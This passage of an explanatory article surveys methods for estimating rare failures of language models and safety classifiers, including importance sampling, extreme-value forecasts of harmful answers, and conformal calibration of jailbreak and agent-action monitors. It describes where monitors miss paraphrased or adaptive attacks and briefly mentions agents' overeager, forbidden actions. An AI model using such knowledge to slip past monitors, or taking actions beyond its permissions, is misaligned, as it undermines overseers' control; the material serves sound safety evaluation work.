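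Two of the four methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produced the rare token. The other two recorded the model's activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare token, so they didn't need to find an input that produced it. The better of these two split each of 65,536 activation vectors into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which gave 4.3 billion artificial vectors. Its estimate was the share of these vectors that would produce the token.

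The table gives each method's average loss, where lower is better. If $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the estimate, the loss is $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$.

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation by recombining activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
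| Importance sampling, each input token chosen separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs altered step by step | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still rough. Its loss of 1.48 is what a method would get if all its estimates were nearly 4 times too low, or all were 11 times too high.

Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. They did this partly because their loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. A developer wouldn't have those probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeats the comparison with a loss that doesn't need the adjustment, and finds that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

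The same paper adds a version of splitting that alters the model's activations instead of its input text. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this version had the lowest loss on two of the three models and tied for the lowest on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations did better because it tended to overestimate. A safety team worried about false reassurance might reasonably prefer recombining activations, even though it is less accurate.

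Extrapolation might reveal the risk of a failure even when its trigger is too hard to find, an advantage that these results don't show. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output. Any search for such an input would fail and give an estimate of zero, yet the probability is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random. But extrapolation relies on an assumption about how activations behave, and the assumption behind recombining them was wrong enough that the method stayed worse than importance sampling even with many more samples.

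### Forecasting the worst query from the worst few

Companies also want to know what will happen when a model receives far more queries than they have tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that the model's answer to each test query would show a harmful behaviour. They then used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of queries.

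Let $p_{\max}(n)$ be the typical probability for the worst of $n$ queries. Under the form of the theory that they used,

$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx A\,n^{-k},$$

where they estimated $A$ and $k$ from the ten worst queries in the test. In other words, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\ln p_{\max}$ by the same factor.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the harmful behaviour with probability $10^{-6}$, and the worst of 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. If the size of the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the harmful behaviour 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test had a probability above 1 in 10,000.

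The team had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They fitted a curve to the ten worst queries in tests of 100 to 1,000, and used it to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, which suggests that the remaining forecasts were often very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

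Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other wording of the same information. A smaller test sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In that test, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt. Small changes in wording can also matter. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each of their harmful requests 25 times. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, one paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

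Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst results on unseen paraphrases, and their forecasts agreed well with the actual results. But they split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request were almost certainly on both sides of the split. This overlap makes the test easier, as it did for the prompt-attack detectors.

### What traffic records give to driving tests

Tests of automated cars show what these methods can do when the natural distribution is known. In an early example, a 2016 study cited in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020), Zhao, Lam and colleagues examined how automated vehicles respond to other drivers' lane changes. They modelled lane changes from records of human driving, made dangerous ones more common in simulation, and used importance weights to convert the results back to ordinary traffic.

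Suppose that in the records, one lane change in 100,000 leaves a dangerously small gap. The simulator raises this to one in ten, so each small-gap case gets a weight of 1/10,000. If the car crashes in 2% of these cases, and never otherwise, its crash rate in ordinary traffic is $0.02/100{,}000$, or one in 5 million lane changes. The car's software affects only the 2%. The frequency of small gaps comes from real roads, and without it the simulation would show how the car handles small gaps but not how often it will crash in ordinary traffic.

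Saved conversations can help estimate how often an AI system misbehaves in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes the beginnings of real past conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model write the next reply. Auditors then check the replies for misbehaviour. Very rare misbehaviour remains hard to measure because the method uses plain sampling. A developer could combine the method with steering, using inputs from real conversations and importance weights to correct for the steered replies. The method is harder to apply to agents that use tools, because the simulation may have to rebuild the files and systems that the agent was changing.

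For attacks, the equivalent would be a record of every real attempt to misuse the system, including undetected ones, and companies don't have such a record. Anthropic's bug bounties recorded hundreds of thousands of attempts, but these came from invited attackers pursuing a prize. Even a complete record would soon go out of date because attackers, unlike most drivers, adapt to the system they face.

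### A different generator gives a different answer

Without a natural distribution of prompts, testers have to invent one, and the estimated probability of failure can depend heavily on their choice. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used splitting to estimate how often random 40-token prompts would cause a model to write at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. The likelihood of each prompt was based on a language model's internal representation of words. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability was 55% using Nemotron's own representation and 0.9% using a small Qwen model's.

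Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as "controlled reference measures" rather than estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

If a generator never produces some kind of attack, it gives that kind a probability of zero, and neither splitting nor importance weighting can correct this. Suppose splitting correctly finds that a classifier misses one in a million of the generator's harmful prompts. If 2% of real attacks are of a kind the generator never produces, and the classifier misses half of those, its real miss rate is about 1%, which is 10,000 times the estimate. More simulation with the same generator would still give an estimate of one in a million.

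### Comparing classifiers and finding their misses

Rare-event simulation is still useful for comparing systems, because it matters more that the systems get the same inputs than that the inputs are realistic. Eshra and colleagues tested two recent open models with prompts from two generators. Qwen3.8-27B wrote excessively long answers to 7.2% of the first generator's prompts and 8.6% of the second's, compared with 0.13% and 0.67% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Qwen's rate was 55 times Nemotron's with the first generator and 13 times with the second, but Qwen was clearly worse with both.

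Steering can also make such comparisons far more precise. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* reports standard errors of about 1% of the error rate for models that fail once in 1,000 to 10,000 questions. At the lower failure rate, plain sampling would need about 100 million questions to be as precise. Similar precision would have been more than enough to rank Redwood's four classifiers. But the paper used mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check, and no program could check for the injuries in Redwood's study.

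A ranking of two classifiers can still reverse on attacks that the generator leaves out, so the one that misses fewer generated prompts may be the worse choice in deployment. Developers can check for this by repeating the comparison with several very different generators. If the order changes, the ranking depends on the kind of attack, and they can investigate which kinds are responsible.

If splitting ends with a harmful prompt that the classifier passes, the classifier has a real weakness, however rarely the generator would produce that prompt. People can read the few hundred prompts left at the last level and discard those that the judge mislabelled. The developer can then train on some of the confirmed misses and keep unrelated ones for testing. Red teamers can also try to turn the confirmed misses into practical attacks.

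## Warning systems with a guaranteed miss rate

Conformal calibration starts with the miss rate the developer will accept and finds a threshold that keeps to it, whereas the methods so far start with a classifier and a threshold and then estimate the miss rate. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used conformal calibration to build warning systems for drivers and warehouse robots, with a guaranteed limit on the share of dangerous situations that pass without an alert.

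### Choosing the threshold

The developer needs $n$ real dangerous cases that played no part in training the classifier. These are the calibration set.

1. Score all $n$ cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose a whole number $k$ and set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score.
3. Flag every new case that scores at least that much.

The classifier then misses a new dangerous case from the same population with probability at most

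$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

This follows from ranking the new case's score together with the $n$ calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the calibration cases, it is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks. The classifier misses it only if it ranks among the $k$ lowest. The argument uses only ranks, so it holds for a bad classifier as well as a good one.

Since $k$ is at least 1, the smallest miss rate a developer can promise is $1/(n+1)$. A 1% promise therefore needs at least 99 dangerous cases, with the threshold at the lowest of their scores, and a 0.1% promise needs 999. (Luo and colleagues' version rounds more cautiously and needs one case more.)

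With fewer dangerous cases, a developer can meet the guarantee only by flagging some cases regardless of their scores. For methods that use only the order of the scores, Luo and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a miss rate of at most $\epsilon$ with $n$ dangerous cases implies a false positive rate of at least $1-(n+1)\epsilon$. With 50 dangerous cases and a guaranteed miss rate of 1%, the false positive rate is at least 49%.

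### An average over calibration sets

The conformal guarantee needs only 99 cases because it is weaker than a 1% upper bound from the rule of three, which takes about 300 straight catches. It holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer draws only one. If those 99 cases happen to include no difficult ones, the threshold will be too high, and the classifier will miss more than 1% of harmful cases for as long as the developer keeps that threshold.

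The true miss rate exceeds 1% whenever all 99 calibration cases score above the lowest-scoring 1% of the population, which has a probability of $0.99^{99}$, or 37%. There is a 5% chance that the true miss rate is above 3%. A larger calibration set makes large deviations from the average less likely. With 999 cases and $k=10$, the average miss rate is still 1%, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above about 1.6%.

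The guarantee also requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. But the guarantee doesn't require new cases to be independent of each other, so misses can come in groups. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but can matter to a company with a large fleet. An AI company is like the fleet company, since many people can copy one jailbreak.

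### Fifty dangerous drives

In the driving experiment, a program predicted how nearby traffic would move, and the warning system scored each situation by how close another road user was predicted to come. A situation counted as dangerous if the actual distance, adjusted for the car's speed and direction, fell below a set limit. The data came from two public collections of recorded drives. Movements recorded in the same scene are related, so the team used only one from each scene.

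One collection supplied 50 to 70 dangerous cases for calibration, and the other supplied about 50. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit and within one or two percentage points of the rate the team had set. The false positive rate on the first collection was well below 1%.

When Luo and colleagues set the miss rate to 6% on the second collection, it varied between splits with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points (a variance of 0.0014). They describe this variation as very low, but in a split one standard deviation worse than average, the system missed nearly 10% of dangerous situations. The variation comes partly from having few dangerous cases to test on and partly from having few to calibrate on.

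The team also calibrated a system that warns when a robot is about to fail to pick up an object. With a 5% miss rate, the system wrongly flagged 11% of successful grasps, and with a 10% miss rate, 4%. When the team replaced the scores with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system flagged 90% to 95% of successful grasps, because random scores can catch 95% of failures only by flagging about 95% of all grasps.

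### Calibrating on generated attacks

If the $n$ cases are synthetic, the ranking argument holds only for new cases from the same generator. The roughly 220 harmful prompts in Anthropic's nuclear test would be enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most 0.5% on further prompts of that sort, but the guarantee would not extend to real users' requests, which are not exchangeable with the generator's prompts.

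Near-copies also limit how low a miss rate a developer can guarantee. The first section's invented test had 1,000 prompts made from 20 attack ideas. For the guarantee to cover new attack ideas, the developer should calibrate on one prompt per idea, just as Luo and colleagues took one movement per scene. That leaves 20 cases, so the lowest miss rate the developer can guarantee is 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

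In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) applied conformal calibration to jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. In most of their datasets, a model wrote the attacks using 13 strategies, and they calibrated on 416 of these conversations. The guarantee held on new conversations from the same generator, even in a test with only 15 calibration conversations. When they calibrated on ten strategies and tested on the other three, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

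The researchers also built a dataset from prompts written by human red teamers. At a 5% false positive rate, 47% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 12.5% and 3.4% in two comparable sets of model-written attacks. They calibrated on each dataset separately, so the results don't show whether a guarantee based on synthetic attacks would hold for human ones. The harmless conversations also differed between the datasets. The test included only 89 human attacks, so their true success rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 58%.

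Even when the same system blocked 15% of harmless conversations, it missed 19% of the human attacks. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% on such attacks, a company would have to block even more harmless conversations.

### Weighting the calibration cases

When the calibration set has the wrong mix of cases, importance weights can correct the threshold in much the same way as they correct an estimated miss rate. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to do this without losing the guarantee. If $w(x)$ is the importance weight of case $x$, the threshold $t$ for a warning system is the highest calibration score for which

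$$\frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\,s(x_i)<t} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)} \le \epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the new case and the $x_i$ are the calibration cases. If all the weights are 1, the left side is $k/(n+1)$ again.

The earlier example had 900 blunt requests and 100 disguised ones, for a service where half of the harmful requests are disguised. Suppose the 50 lowest scores all belong to disguised requests. Without weights, a 5% limit on the miss rate puts the threshold at the 50th lowest score. The classifier then misses about half of the disguised requests, which is 25% of all harmful requests in deployment. With a weight of 5 for each disguised request and 0.56 for each blunt one, the threshold moves down to the 10th lowest score. The classifier then misses about 10% of the disguised requests, or 5% of all harmful requests, but the lower threshold also produces more false positives.

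Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They calculated ranges that should contain the true noise level 90% of the time. When they changed the mix of test conditions, the unweighted ranges contained the true level only 82.2% of the time. Using the true weights raised this to 90.8%, and using estimated weights raised it to 91.0%. But the data had only five input variables, and the researchers had created that change in the mix themselves, in a form that one of their estimation methods fitted exactly.

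A developer can estimate the weights by training a second classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones. If it gives an input probability $p$ of being new, the weight is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) explains that the guarantee requires the estimated weights to be exact or close approximations.

This is difficult with text. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried the correction on four safety classifiers. For three of them, the second classifier separated old and new inputs perfectly, and every weight fell to the minimum the program allowed. Because the weights were then equal, the correction had no effect, and no error message appeared. Compressing each input's representation to 32 numbers raised the share of cases in which the method's answer included the right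 label by 20.5 and 33 percentage points for two of the classifiers. Leong measured this improvement on only one of five types of shift and describes it as empirical, with no guarantee.

Synthetic and real requests may be as easy to tell apart as prompts from different datasets were in Fomin's experiment. A more basic obstacle is that the developer needs a sample of real harmful cases to estimate weights for them, and a developer with a large enough sample could calibrate on it directly. Weighting is more practical when the developer knows how common each kind of harm is in real use and has calibration cases of every kind.

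### When the inputs stay the same

Weights can correct for a change in which inputs arrive, but not for a change in what those inputs lead to. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of change in *Available Guardrails*. Their guarantee, which comes from exact binomial tests, covers the share of a system's answers that are right, not its miss rate. The system answers only when it is confident enough, and the standard target is for at least 90% of its answers to be right.

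The shift experiment used software that sorts customer requests by what the customer wants. In the first part, the researchers raised the share of requests that fit none of its categories to 30%.

| Response to the changed mix | Answers that were right | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | Not reported |
| Use the exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Use estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |

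The exact weights restored the guarantee, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. With estimated weights, it answered more requests but fell short of the target.

In the second part, the researchers kept the requests the same and turned some confident, correct answers into errors. The old and new inputs had the same distribution, so every weight was 1, reweighting had no effect, and only new labels could help. When they changed 5% of the outcomes, recalibrating on new labels brought accuracy back to 91.3%, with 51.7% of requests answered. At 10%, the system could not certify any threshold and answered no requests.

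Such changes are also hard to notice. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks. A severe change in the inputs can be much more obvious. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests of security software, the conformal method rejected every possible label for 96% to 100% of cases after a move to a different dataset. That failure is visible without knowing the correct labels, but no such sign appears if the inputs haven't changed.

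A safety classifier's miss rate can rise when a rule change makes previously harmless commands harmful. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands a day that score above the threshold and 1,000 that score below it. At first, 95 of the high-scoring commands and 5 of the low-scoring ones are harmful, so the miss rate is 5%. The company then forbids deleting shared files, which makes another 40 of the low-scoring commands harmful. The miss rate rises to 45 in 140, or 32%, even though the agent runs the same commands.

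A conformal miss-rate guarantee still holds when only the base rate changes. The threshold depends only on the dangerous cases, so Luo and colleagues could change the share of dangerous situations in their data without affecting the guarantee.

### A guarantee worth having

Conformal calibration best suits harm that recurs in similar forms and doesn't adapt to the classifier, such as an AI agent's mistakes. Attackers who adapt break the exchangeability that the guarantee requires. For an agent's mistakes, a company could collect new incidents, calibrate on them, and repeat the process whenever it changes the agent.

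A company might realistically have about as many incidents to work with as Anthropic had overeager actions, which was 52. With 52 suitable cases, the lowest miss rate it could guarantee is 1 in 53, or 1.9%. Anthropic would need a fresh set because it tuned the classifier on the old one, and the guarantee would cover only the kind of incident that people notice.

Whether the company can use the threshold then depends on its false positive rate. At the robot system's rate of 11%, a service with ten million exchanges a day would wrongly flag about 1.1 million of them. Blocking that many would make the service unusable, but sending them to a slower classifier might be practical. In that case, a guarantee on the first classifier's miss rate wouldn't apply to the whole system, because the second classifier can clear harmful cases that the first has flagged, as in auto mode. To guarantee a 1% miss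 rate overall, the company would have to calibrate the two classifiers together, using the system's final decisions on real harmful cases.
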